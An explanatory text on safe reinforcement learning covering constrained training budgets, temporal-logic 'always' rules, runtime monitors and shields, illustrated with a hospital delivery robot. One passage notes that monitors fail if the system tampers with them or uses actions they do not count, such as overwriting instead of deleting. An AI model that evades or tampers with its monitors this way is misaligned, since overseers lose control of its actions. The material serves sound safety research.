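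With the four-legged robot, primal-dual training kept costs approximately within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. Its costs then rose faster than the multiplier could respond. Starting with a very high multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest environments, but it could reduce the reward substantially. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark suite, also reports that a high starting multiplier makes exploration safer but can stop the agent from completing its task. The suite is the successor to Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which gave the field a common set of navigation tasks with costs. The two suites made PPO-Lagrangian the standard baseline. It combines the multiplier with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm that limits the size of each policy update.

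Later tests were less favourable to CPO. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that Lagrangian methods stayed above the cost limit for long stretches of training on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On four tasks, CPO's costs stayed near or above the limit, with frequent violations. The paper promotes a competing method, so its authors had less reason to tune the older ones well. The result still fits the mathematics, since neither method guarantees that the agent stays within budget while it learns.

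### Violations after training

If training takes place in a simulator, only the finished policy can hurt anyone. Tomilin and colleagues evaluated seven safe reinforcement learning methods on eight tasks, such as steering around hazards or walking without letting certain legs touch the ground. They trained each agent for 500 million steps with ten random seeds, then averaged cost and reward over 128 test episodes. The cost budget was 25 per episode. No method was best on all tasks, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved.

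Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost is below 25, so a safe policy can still go over budget in individual episodes. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) shows how large such excesses can be. The researchers trained a simulated car with PPO-Lagrangian in six runs and tested each run for 200 episodes. The mean cost was 36.1. The car exceeded the limit in 20.8% of episodes and exceeded four times the limit in 13.2%. The episodes over the limit were enough to bring the mean cost to at least 60% of the limit, even if every other episode had cost nothing. Adding signals from a vision-language model brought no detectable improvement.

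Responding with a stricter budget than necessary can backfire. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), PPO-Lagrangian had the worst reward and safety results of all the methods compared when its limit was lowered from 25 to 2. The agents trained for at most 5 million steps, so longer training might have helped.

Wagner and colleagues object in principle to positive budgets when the cost represents a catastrophe. A budget of 25 makes sense for machine wear or battery use, but a robot working near people has no acceptable number of collisions. They also argue that researchers end up tuning the budget like any other training setting, when safety requirements should determine it. They report that with a zero budget, existing methods tend either to keep violating the constraint or to avoid violations by hardly doing the task. Their experiments concern only the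 finished policy and assume that violations during training do no damage.

Researchers have started to apply constrained training to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. SafeVLA, a 2025 method, frames this training as a CMDP in simulated homes, with costs for unsafe events such as collisions. A simulator can count every collision, but a physical robot can count only those it detects. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that sensors only partly measure the robot and its surroundings. If a robot knocks over a glass behind its arm and no sensor registers it, the measured cost stays at zero and the budget appears to hold.

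## What does an "always" rule say?

A budget of one minute per delivery lets the hospital robot block the emergency corridor for 4 minutes on a quarter of its deliveries. To keep the corridor clear at all times, the hospital needs a requirement that applies to every step of every run. Computer scientists write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs. An "always" rule is an LTL formula that requires a condition to hold at every step of the trajectory.

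### Four operators and three rules

LTL starts from basic facts that are true or false at each step, such as "the corridor is blocked" or "the agent deletes the file". The symbols $\neg$ (not), $\lor$ (or) and $\rightarrow$ (if-then) combine facts about one step, and four temporal operators connect different steps. At step $i$ of a trajectory, they have these meanings:

- **Next**, $X\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at step $i+1$.
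- **Always**, $G\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at step $i$ and at every later step.
- **Eventually**, $F\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at step $i$ or at some later step.
- **Until**, $\varphi\, U\, \psi$: $\psi$ holds at some step $j \ge i$, and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ to $j-1$.

A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first step. The rule "never block the corridor" is then simply

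$$G\,\neg\text{blocked}.$$

"Never delete a file before it has a backup" is harder to write correctly. The obvious attempt is $\neg\text{delete}\ U\ \text{backup}$, but "until" requires the backup to happen at some point, so an agent that never touched the file would violate the formula. The correct version also allows runs without any deletion:

$$(\neg\text{delete}\ U\ \text{backup}) \ \lor\ G\,\neg\text{delete}.$$

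The third rule is "answer every alarm within five steps":

$$G\big(\text{alarm} \rightarrow (\text{answer} \lor X\,\text{answer} \lor XX\,\text{answer} \lor \dots \lor XXXXX\,\text{answer})\big).$$

Without the time limit it would be $G(\text{alarm} \rightarrow F\,\text{answer})$, which allows any delay as long as an answer comes in the end.

LTL was designed for sequences that never end, but a delivery ends. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, repeat the last state forever. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, interpret the formulas directly on finite sequences.

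### Why later repair does not help

Alpern and Schneider divide requirements by how a violation comes to light. They treat a property $P$ as a set of runs, namely those that satisfy the requirement. Let $\sigma$ be an infinite run, $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ states, and $\sigma_i\beta$ those states followed by some continuation $\beta$. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \notin P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

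If $P$ is a safety property, every run that violates $P$ has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can extend to a run in $P$. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, meaning that every finite beginning $\alpha$ has some continuation $\beta$ with $\alpha\beta \in P$.

The corridor rule is a safety property, and its bad prefix ends at the step when the robot first blocks the corridor. The alarm rule with a time limit is also a safety property, and its bad prefix ends five steps after an unanswered alarm. Without the limit, the alarm rule is a liveness property, because an answer could always come later, so no finite observation could establish a violation.

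Some requirements combine safety and liveness. The formula $\neg\text{delete}\ U\ \text{backup}$ requires that no deletion comes before a backup, which is a safety property, and that a backup eventually happens, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

A test on the final state allows a robot to repair a violation before the plan ends. If the last state is treated as repeating forever, "the corridor ends up clear" becomes $F\,G\,\neg\text{blocked}$, which is a liveness property. A robot that has blocked the corridor for 3 minutes can still satisfy it by driving out. Driving out can't satisfy the "always" rule $G\,\neg\text{blocked}$, because the run already contains a blocked state. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraint also rules out later repair.

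The hospital could also require that the robot never finish a delivery with the corridor blocked. This is a safety property, because nothing the robot does after finishing can undo the violation. But the bad prefix ends only when the delivery does, so the robot can block the corridor along the way if it clears it before finishing.

### Running a rule beside the system

To check a rule while the agent acts, a monitor needs to store only the information about the past that the rule depends on. It can use a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves from one to another as it reads each step. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* gives the example of a program that must not send messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state meaning "no file read yet". When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to a second state, which has no transition for sending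 a message, so an attempt to send one from there is a violation.

For the three rules above, an automaton with an explicit "violated" state needs to record the following:

| Rule | What the automaton records | States |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | not violated, or violated | 2 |
| Backup | no backup yet, backup made, or violated | 3 |
| Alarm | no alarm waiting, oldest unanswered alarm 0 to 4 steps old, or violated | 7 |

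Designers do not have to construct Büchi automata (finite automata that read infinite sequences) by hand. Alpern and Schneider (1987) note in *Recognizing safety and liveness* that mechanical procedures translate temporal formulas into these automata.

The next step is to merge the automaton with the model of the environment. The enlarged state is a pair $(s,q)$, where $s$ is the original state and $q$ is the state of the automaton. If $\delta$ is the automaton's transition function, the enlarged model moves according to

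$$p\big((s',q')\,|\,(s,q),a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s'|s,a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q,s,a),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A trajectory satisfies the rule exactly when the enlarged state never contains $q = \text{violated}$. This turns a requirement on the whole trajectory into a requirement on single states, which ordinary planning and learning algorithms can handle. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) use this construction in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* to reduce any safety property to avoiding an unsafe state.

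The two-state automaton in the first row of the table is a permanent marker that switches on when the robot blocks the corridor. The automaton never leaves "violated", so the final enlarged state shows harm that the final physical state does not.

Adding the automata makes the model larger. The three automata together have 12 combinations without a violation, plus one shared "violated" state, so a hospital model with 1,000 states grows to at most 13,000. The backup rule, however, applies to each file separately. With 20 files, the automata must record which ones have backups, and there are $2^{20}$ (about a million) possibilities. The automata don't need to record the backups if the original state already does.

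Classical planning uses the simplest always rules directly. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues studied conditions that must be false in every state a plan passes through. They compared several ways of enforcing these conditions, giving each planner 30 minutes per problem. The planner solved 93 of 573 problems when they encoded the rule's automaton into the planning problem, and 271 when it discarded every state in which the condition was true. The encoding did badly mainly because the standard software expanded the long conditions into far larger formulas.

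Steinmetz and colleagues also taught the planner to recognise states from which it could no longer reach the goal without making the condition true. This raised the number of solved problems only slightly, to 279 at best. It helped much more on 290 problems that had no permissible plan. The planner proved that no such plan existed for up to 139 of these, compared with 83 when it only discarded violating states.

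### What a monitor can enforce

A planner looks for a whole plan that obeys the rule. A monitor has a harder job, because it watches a system it did not design and has to react one step at a time. Schneider studied monitors that stop a system when its next step would violate a policy, and derived three conditions that any enforceable policy must meet:

- The policy must judge each run on its own, without reference to other possible runs.
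- A run that is unacceptable so far must stay unacceptable however it continues, because the monitor cannot see the future.
- Every violation must show up after finitely many steps.

Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor of this kind cannot enforce a liveness property such as "every alarm eventually gets an answer". It also cannot exactly enforce the budget of a constrained Markov decision process, because a single 4-minute blockage neither meets nor breaks a limit on an average. The monitor could instead enforce a stricter policy, such as never entering the corridor, but this would lower the expected reward.

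Such a monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. Time keeps passing after the monitor stops the system, so the violation happens anyway. If the limit is in execution steps, the rule holds because a stopped system takes no further steps.

The same problem arises with a rule that the robot must not block the corridor for more than two minutes at a time. If a monitor cuts the power just before the two minutes are up, the robot will be unable to move out of the way and will break the rule.

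In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues make this precise by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. They show that a monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse each login, but cannot enforce delivery within three time units of a request. Both rules are safety properties, but the delivery rule is broken when the clock ticks past the deadline, and the monitor cannot stop the clock. The alarm rule has the same form as the delivery rule, so if its steps are clock ticks, a monitor that can only stop the robot cannot enforce it.

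Later monitors can do more than stop the system. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, analyse monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program runs as if they had happened, then release them once the series turns out to be valid, much as databases handle transactions. It can therefore enforce some properties that are not safety properties, such as the requirement that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit.

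The technique fails for actions that depend on the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send the email. A robot's movements are just as hard to hold back, because its next camera image depends on where it actually went.

Deadlines require a monitor that acts without waiting for the system. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, presents one that can trigger actions just before a clock tick. If a user asks a company to delete some data and the law allows 30 days, the monitor orders the deletion before the deadline passes. This works only if the time between ticks is longer than the sum of the system's processing time, a round trip of messages and the monitor's own delay. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, also by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, tests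 a faster version on six benchmarks, where it handled between 1,000 and 10,000 events per second at best.

A monitor like this could enforce the alarm rule if answering an alarm only means sending an electronic acknowledgement. If the robot has to drive to a bedside, an order given at the last tick comes too late.

All of these results assume that the monitor sees every relevant action and that the system cannot tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule protects only against those its author has identified. Likewise, a ban on deleting files without a backup fails if the agent can overwrite a file and the monitor does not count overwriting as deletion.

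### An always rule as a zero budget

The enlarged state also connects always rules to budgets. Let the cost be 1 at the step when the automaton enters "violated", and 0 at every other step. The automaton enters that state at most once, so the total cost of a run is 1 if the run violates the rule and 0 if it does not. Without discounting, the expected cost is therefore

$$J_c(\pi) = 1 \cdot P_\pi(\text{violation}) + 0 \cdot P_\pi(\text{no violation}) = P_\pi(\text{violation}).$$

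A budget $d$ on this cost caps the probability of violation at $d$, so a budget of zero means the rule holds with probability one. For runs of limited length in a model with finitely many states and actions, this is the same as holding on every run that can occur. In the corridor example, $d = 1/4$ allows the same mixture of routes as the budget of one minute, and $d = 0$ leaves only the long route.

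Discounting does not change what a zero budget requires, because a violation at any finite step still has a positive cost. With a positive budget, discounting makes $J_c$ understate the probability of violation.

The equivalence concerns what a policy must achieve and does not remove the difficulties of training with a zero budget.

### How small risks add up

An engineer might settle for a very small risk at each step instead of none. If each step violates the rule with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one violation in $N$ steps is

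$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, or 0.1% per step, the total risk is 9.5% after 100 steps, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000. To keep it below 1% over 1,000 steps, the risk per step has to be about 1 in 100,000. The exact figures assume that the risks are independent, but the total can never exceed $N\varepsilon$, so 1 in 100,000 per step is enough even if they are related.

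If the risk per step never falls below some fixed positive level, a violation is certain in the long run. Könighofer and colleagues therefore often limit the risk over a finite number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the expected battery life. In one of their examples, an action has a 10% chance of leading to a bad state, and the total risk over four steps must not exceed 10%. The agent may take the action once, but taking it twice would raise the total risk to 19%, even though each use alone is within the limit.

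### Violations of different sizes

An "always" rule does not distinguish between small and large violations. Blocking the corridor for ten seconds and blocking it for an hour both lead to the same "violated" state. Once the robot has entered the corridor, the rule gives it no reason to leave, because nothing it does afterwards can change that state.

This matters most when some violations are permitted or unavoidable. Suppose the robot also has a third route, which earns 12 but blocks the corridor for 40 minutes. If the probability of violation is limited to $1/4$, the robot does best by taking this route on a quarter of its deliveries and the long route on the rest. This raises its expected reward from 7 to 7.5 and the average blockage from 1 minute to 10. A budget in minutes would have made the 40-minute route unattractive, because each minute of blocking earns far less there than on the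 4-minute route.

A designer can distinguish some blockage durations by adding rules with time limits, such as one against any blockage longer than two minutes, each with its own limit on the probability of violation. Assigning a cost to every minute of blockage distinguishes all durations, but it again requires a cost function and a positive budget.

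## How does a shield decide which actions to block?

Schneider's monitors stop a system when its next step would break a rule. That can be too late, because by then the system may have no step left that obeys the rule. A shield uses the same automata, but its designers compute in advance which states lead to this situation. The shield then blocks or replaces any action that could take the agent to one of those states.

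The idea is older than its use in machine learning. In 1987, Ramadge and Wonham founded supervisory control theory, in which a controller can disable certain actions of the system below it. Bloem and colleagues showed in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) how to compute such a component automatically from a safety specification and attach it to a running system. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues put a shield between a learning agent and its environment, so that the agent obeys the specification while it is still learning.

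### A game against the environment

The computation models a safety game between the agent and the environment. In each round, the agent chooses an action, then the environment chooses any of that action's possible outcomes, however unlikely. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state, which here means one where the rule's automaton has moved to "violated".

Let $\text{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of states that action $a$ can lead to from state $s$, and let $D_0$ be the set of unsafe states. The algorithm works backwards from $D_0$ and repeatedly adds states from which the environment can force the play into the set it already has:

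$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \text{Post}(s,a) \cap D_k \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every action } a \,\}.$$

With finitely many states, the set eventually stops growing at a fixpoint $D$, which contains the unsafe states and all the dangerous ones. The remaining states form the safe set, also called the winning region. From each of them, the agent can follow the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ exactly when every state in $\text{Post}(s,a)$ belongs to the safe set.

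Suppose the hospital robot must never block the emergency corridor. Its short route leads from its dock through a hall, down a ramp and into a vestibule before it reaches the corridor. The vestibule door locks behind the robot, and the robot cannot wait inside, so it can only drive on into the corridor. If it tries to reverse on the ramp, it may slip and roll into the vestibule.

| Location | Actions and where they can lead | Result |
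|---|---|---|
| Corridor | (rule already broken) | unsafe |
| Vestibule | forward: corridor | dangerous, round 1 |
| Ramp | forward: vestibule; reverse: hall or vestibule | dangerous, round 2 |
| Hall | forward: ramp; back: dock | safe |
| Dock | short route: hall; long route: ward | safe |
| Ward | stay: ward | safe |

A third round adds nothing, so the algorithm stops. The finished shield blocks only one action, driving forward from the hall. A monitor that checks only one step ahead would let the robot into the vestibule, where it would have no permitted action.

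If the robot could wait in the vestibule, however, it could stay there forever without blocking the corridor, so the vestibule would belong to the safe set. The shield would let the robot enter but never leave. A safety game rules out harm but does not require the agent to finish its task. A designer can fix this by adding a delivery deadline, which is also a safety property and makes endless waiting a violation. Another remedy, described by Könighofer and colleagues, is to block any state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. This is enough if the agent keeps exploring and so eventually reaches the goal.

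Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or not. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The resulting game has 602 states, and solving it produces a limit that nobody wrote into the rules. The agent cannot open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out.

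To build the game, the designer needs only a coarse model of what can happen. The model must include every outcome that matters for safety and may include some that never occur. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield then enforces the rule and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

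### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

The two arrangements enforce the rule equally well but affect learning differently. A pre-shield leaves the final choice to the learning algorithm. It is simple to add when the algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions, as versions of PPO and deep Q-learning do, but can be hard to add otherwise. A post-shield requires no such support from the agent. The 2017 preprint of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* notes that it even works on an agent that has finished training and follows a fixed policy.

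When a post-shield replaces an action during training, the designer has to choose how to reward the action that the agent chose but did not carry out. Suppose the robot in the hall chooses "forward" and the shield sends it back to the dock instead. The training program can credit "forward" with the reward for going back. The robot then learns that "forward" is as good as "back", which does no harm while the shield is on, but the robot may drive onto the ramp if someone removes the shield. The program can instead penalize the robot for choosing "forward", but Alshiekh and colleagues note that this does not guarantee that the final policy avoids it. Under either scheme, the shield has to stay on after training.

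Replacing actions can also slow exploration. To limit this, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. The agent can then update its estimates for all the rejected actions in a single step.

An algorithm that converges to an optimal policy in ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. This argument requires that the shield choose replacements by a fixed rule and that the agent can observe the shield's state. The corridor rule adds nothing to observe, but if the robot must answer alarms within five steps, the agent needs to know how long the oldest alarm has been waiting. Könighofer and colleagues suggest loosening a shield as the agent becomes more skilled, but the convergence argument does not apply while the shield is changing.

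### Early experiments

The 2018 experiments used small problems. In two gridworlds, one 9 by 9 and the other 15 by 9 with a moving obstacle, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without crashing. Computing each shield took less than 2 seconds. In the smaller world, only the unshielded agents had episodes with negative reward, and the shielded agent tended to learn faster. In the larger world, only one shielded variant found the best path. It submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for rejected ones.

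The other tests had similar results. In one, a small neural network learned to drive a simulated car around a block, using sensors that reported walls closer than 60 pixels. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing when the simulation ended. In the water tank test, shielded and unshielded agents both found the best policy, but the shielded agents found it much sooner. In a game modelled on Pac-Man, with one ghost on an 18 by 5 grid, the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode on.

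The 2025 article by Könighofer and colleagues includes a similar test of a pre-shield on a delivery drone. A second drone shares the airspace and is modeled as trying to collide with the first, so the guarantee covers anything the second drone can do. In results averaged over five training runs, the shielded agent never violated the rule and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually reached a similar reward after many collisions.

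In these tests, avoiding collisions was a large part of what the agent had to learn, so a shield that prevented them made the task much easier. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that shields can also slow learning, because an agent can learn something general from visiting unsafe states.

### When every action has some risk

A safety game treats a one-in-a-million outcome like a certain one. If sensors occasionally fail or other vehicles can behave erratically, the safe set may be empty. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the risk of a safety violation within $h$ steps is below a threshold $\varepsilon$.

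The risk after an action depends on what the agent does next, so the designer assumes that it will act as safely as possible from then on. Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s$ within $h$ steps. If $s$ is unsafe, $x_h(s) = 1$ for every $h$. Otherwise $x_0(s) = 0$, and

$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s').$$

This is a dynamic program, which means that it computes the values for each horizon from those for the next shorter one. The shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if

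$$\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s') \le \varepsilon.$$

Suppose the robot slips in 1% of its attempts to reverse on the ramp. From the vestibule, the corridor is one step away and unavoidable, so $x_1 = 1$ there. On the ramp, driving forward is certain to lead to the corridor, while reversing has a risk of 0.01, so $x_2 = 0.01$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $h = 3$, the shield lets the robot drive from the hall onto the ramp, but then allows it only to reverse. With $h = 2$, the shield computes zero risk for entering the ramp, because the corridor is three steps from the hall and the horizon is too short to include it.

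If a supply cupboard is on the ramp, the robot has a reason to go there often. Each visit passes the test, but after 100 visits the probability that the robot has blocked the corridor at least once is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%.

### Four steps at ten per cent each

The same problem arises in an example from Könighofer and colleagues. At each step, the agent can choose a safe action $A$ or a risky action $B$, which has a 10% chance of leading to a bad state. The total risk over four steps is limited to 10%.

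At the first step, the shield allows $B$, because the agent could choose $A$ from then on and the total risk would be exactly 0.1. If the agent chooses $B$ and survives, the shield makes the same calculation at the second step. The risk already taken is in the past, and the lowest achievable risk after choosing $B$ here is again 0.1, so the shield allows it again. The same happens at the third and fourth steps. In 1,000 runs of an agent that always chooses $B$, about 100 would fail at the first step, 90 at the second, 81 at the third and 73 at the fourth. The total risk is

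$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%,$$

more than three times the limit. Every decision passed the test because a safe continuation existed, and the agent never took it.

The shield could instead remember earlier risks and allow $B$ only if the agent has not yet used it, which keeps the total at 10%. Könighofer and colleagues object that such policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict an agent because of dangers it has already escaped. But if the limit applies to the whole run, as in this example, the shield has to count the risks the agent survived.

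The shield could also ban $B$ altogether. That works here because $A$ is always available, but in many systems a ban would leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist. Könighofer and colleagues prefer the test based only on future risk. Their $\varepsilon$ therefore limits the lowest achievable risk after each decision, not the risk of the whole run.

One experiment tested such shields on a drone that had to deliver a package between buildings. In each grid cell, wind had a 5% probability of pushing the drone off course. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used a risk threshold $\varepsilon$ of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the drone flew all the way around a building and its final reward was lower. With the other two thresholds, it still flew between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than the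 unshielded drone. It also learned faster and earned more reward with these thresholds than with no shield or with $\varepsilon = 0$. So a forward-looking shield can be useful in practice even though its threshold does not bound the total risk.

### Why no shield can allow every safe policy

For absolute rules, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can do both.

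The proof needs only five states, and the hospital can illustrate it. Suppose deliveries start in the east wing or the west wing with equal probability. From either wing, the robot can take a route that always blocks the corridor or one that never does. The probability of blocking must not exceed 50%. A robot that takes the blocking route from only one wing, whether east or west, meets this limit. A robot that takes it from both wings exceeds the limit because it blocks the corridor on every delivery.

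A delivery starts in the east, and the robot heads for the corridor. If the shield stops the robot, it may have interfered with a safe one. If the shield lets the robot pass, it must stop the robot on deliveries from the west, which interferes with the other safe robot. The right decision depends on what the robot would have done if it had started in the other wing, but the shield observes only one run.

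Heck and colleagues therefore study shields that give up part of one guarantee. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the risk that the agent has added, and allows the next action $a_t$ as long as

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,a_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big) \ \le\ \nu - V_{\min}(s_0).$$

Here $\nu$ is the risk limit, $V_{\min}(s)$ is the lowest achievable risk from state $s$, and $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ is the lowest achievable risk after taking action $a$ there. $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the path up to step $k$. In the four-step example, the shield allows the first $B$, which adds 0.1. A second $B$ would add $0.9 \times 0.1$ and bring the total to 0.19, so the shield blocks it and the limit holds. In the hospital, heading for the corridor adds $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ from either wing. The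 shield allows this from both wings, and the robot obstructs the corridor every time.

The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the agent would have done the worst everywhere else. It is safe, but it never lets the robot into the hospital corridor, and it was overly conservative in the experiments.

A third method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then adds choices one at a time from a record of the agent's behaviour, and keeps each one only if the riskiest policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. If the record begins with a delivery from the east, the robot may use the corridor from the east but never from the west. The order of the record affects which choices the shield allows, but the limit always holds. The method can also build the shield while the agent is in use, if it updates the shield only between runs. Heck and colleagues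 prove that updates during a run can let unsafe policies through, even though each shield in the sequence is safe on its own.

They compared the shields on three grid problems and a power-management problem, each with three agents and three risk limits. The table shows the results for the smaller of two drone-delivery grids, with an agent that ignored safety and a risk limit of 20%:

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of choices allowed |
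|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Only the safest actions | 0% | 20.7% |
| Compares each action with the safest one | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from recorded behaviour | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built while running | 16.0% | 53.8% |

The third row shows a variant of an older, widely used kind of shield that judges each action separately. It had no effect here. It did better with an agent that moved at random in the same grid, where it allowed 83.9% of choices and kept the risk at 5.2%, while the two constructed shields allowed only about 72%. That result was not guaranteed in advance, whereas the constructed shields always meet the limit.

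### Carrying the remaining risk along

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem by making the agent state its plans. They add a number $q$ to the state, the probability of violation that the agent may still use up. It starts at the overall limit. With each decision, the agent also assigns a new allowance $\alpha(s')$ to every state $s'$ that might come next. If the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, the shield accepts the decision only if

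$$\sum_a \pi(a) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s') \ \text{ for every } s'.$$

Under the first condition, the average risk the agent assigns to the next states cannot exceed its current allowance. In the second, $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from $s'$, so the agent cannot set an allowance for $s'$ below that lowest risk. An unsafe state always has an allowance of 1.

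In the four-step example, the agent starts with $q = 0.1$. If it chooses $B$, the bad state uses the whole allowance ($0.1 \times 1$), so the next state gets 0 and the agent must choose $A$ from then on. If it chooses $A$ first, it keeps the 0.1 for later. In the hospital, the robot starts with 0.5 and has to divide it before it knows where the delivery will begin. It can assign 1 to the east and 0 to the west, the reverse, or 0.5 to each. With 0.5 assigned to each, it may enter the corridor with probability 0.5 from either wing.

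Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the agent can learn under this shield stays within the limit, both during and after training. They also prove that the best such policy comes as close as desired to the best safe policy overall if $\beta$ is accurate enough and some policy stays strictly below the limit. The impossibility proof still holds, because it concerns shields that receive only the path so far and the agent's next choice, while this shield also receives the agent's commitments for states it may never visit. The shield makes the learning problem larger, because it adds numbers to both the states and the actions.

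The experiments covered six environments, with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded PPO agent kept to the limit throughout. It usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, but much more slowly in two tasks where the direct path led through lava and the safe path was a detour. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO appeared to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in every environment.

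The proof requires exact probabilities for everything that affects safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with ranges estimated from samples, and requires the first condition to hold for the worst probabilities in each range. Suppose the estimated range for $B$'s probability of failure is 8% to 12%. With an allowance of 0.1, the agent may no longer choose $B$ outright, because the worst case is 0.12. It may choose $B$ with a probability of up to $0.1/0.12$, or about 83%, if it then chooses only $A$. As more samples arrive, the range narrows and the shield becomes less restrictive. The guarantee holds with the same confidence as the ranges. In the paper's experiments, shields built from single best estimates of the probabilities could violate the limit.

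### Shields that learn the risk

Other researchers train a neural network to predict the risk instead of building a model of the environment. *ProSh* (2025) keeps a formal guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy of a backup critic, a network trained to estimate future cost. The paper's theory covers only environments in which each action has a single outcome.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier method that estimates only whether the next action is safe, and so cannot detect the danger of a vestibule. The paper shields whole manoeuvres instead, such as "drive to the next junction". It defines a manoeuvre's safety as the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps. A critic learns this value from experience. The shield multiplies each manoeuvre's probability by its estimated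 safety, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This makes risky manoeuvres less likely but does not block them outright. For example, if the agent would choose each of two manoeuvres half the time, and their estimated safety is 0.9 and 0.1, it now chooses them 90% and 10% of the time.

Ascari and colleagues tested this with ten random seeds in a simulated city where pedestrians occupy the shortest route during school hours. On the larger of two maps, an agent whose critic had trained beforehand committed almost no violations. When the critic learned at the same time as the agent, the agent committed 87% fewer violations than without a shield and 83% fewer than with a Lagrangian penalty. The method makes harm rarer but does not rule it out, because the risky manoeuvre keeps a positive probability unless its estimated safety is exactly zero.

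### How large a problem a shield can handle

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the size of its graph, and the dynamic program takes time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps in the horizon. Each feature of the environment multiplies the number of states. If one robot can be in 1,000 positions, three robots have a billion combinations of positions. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

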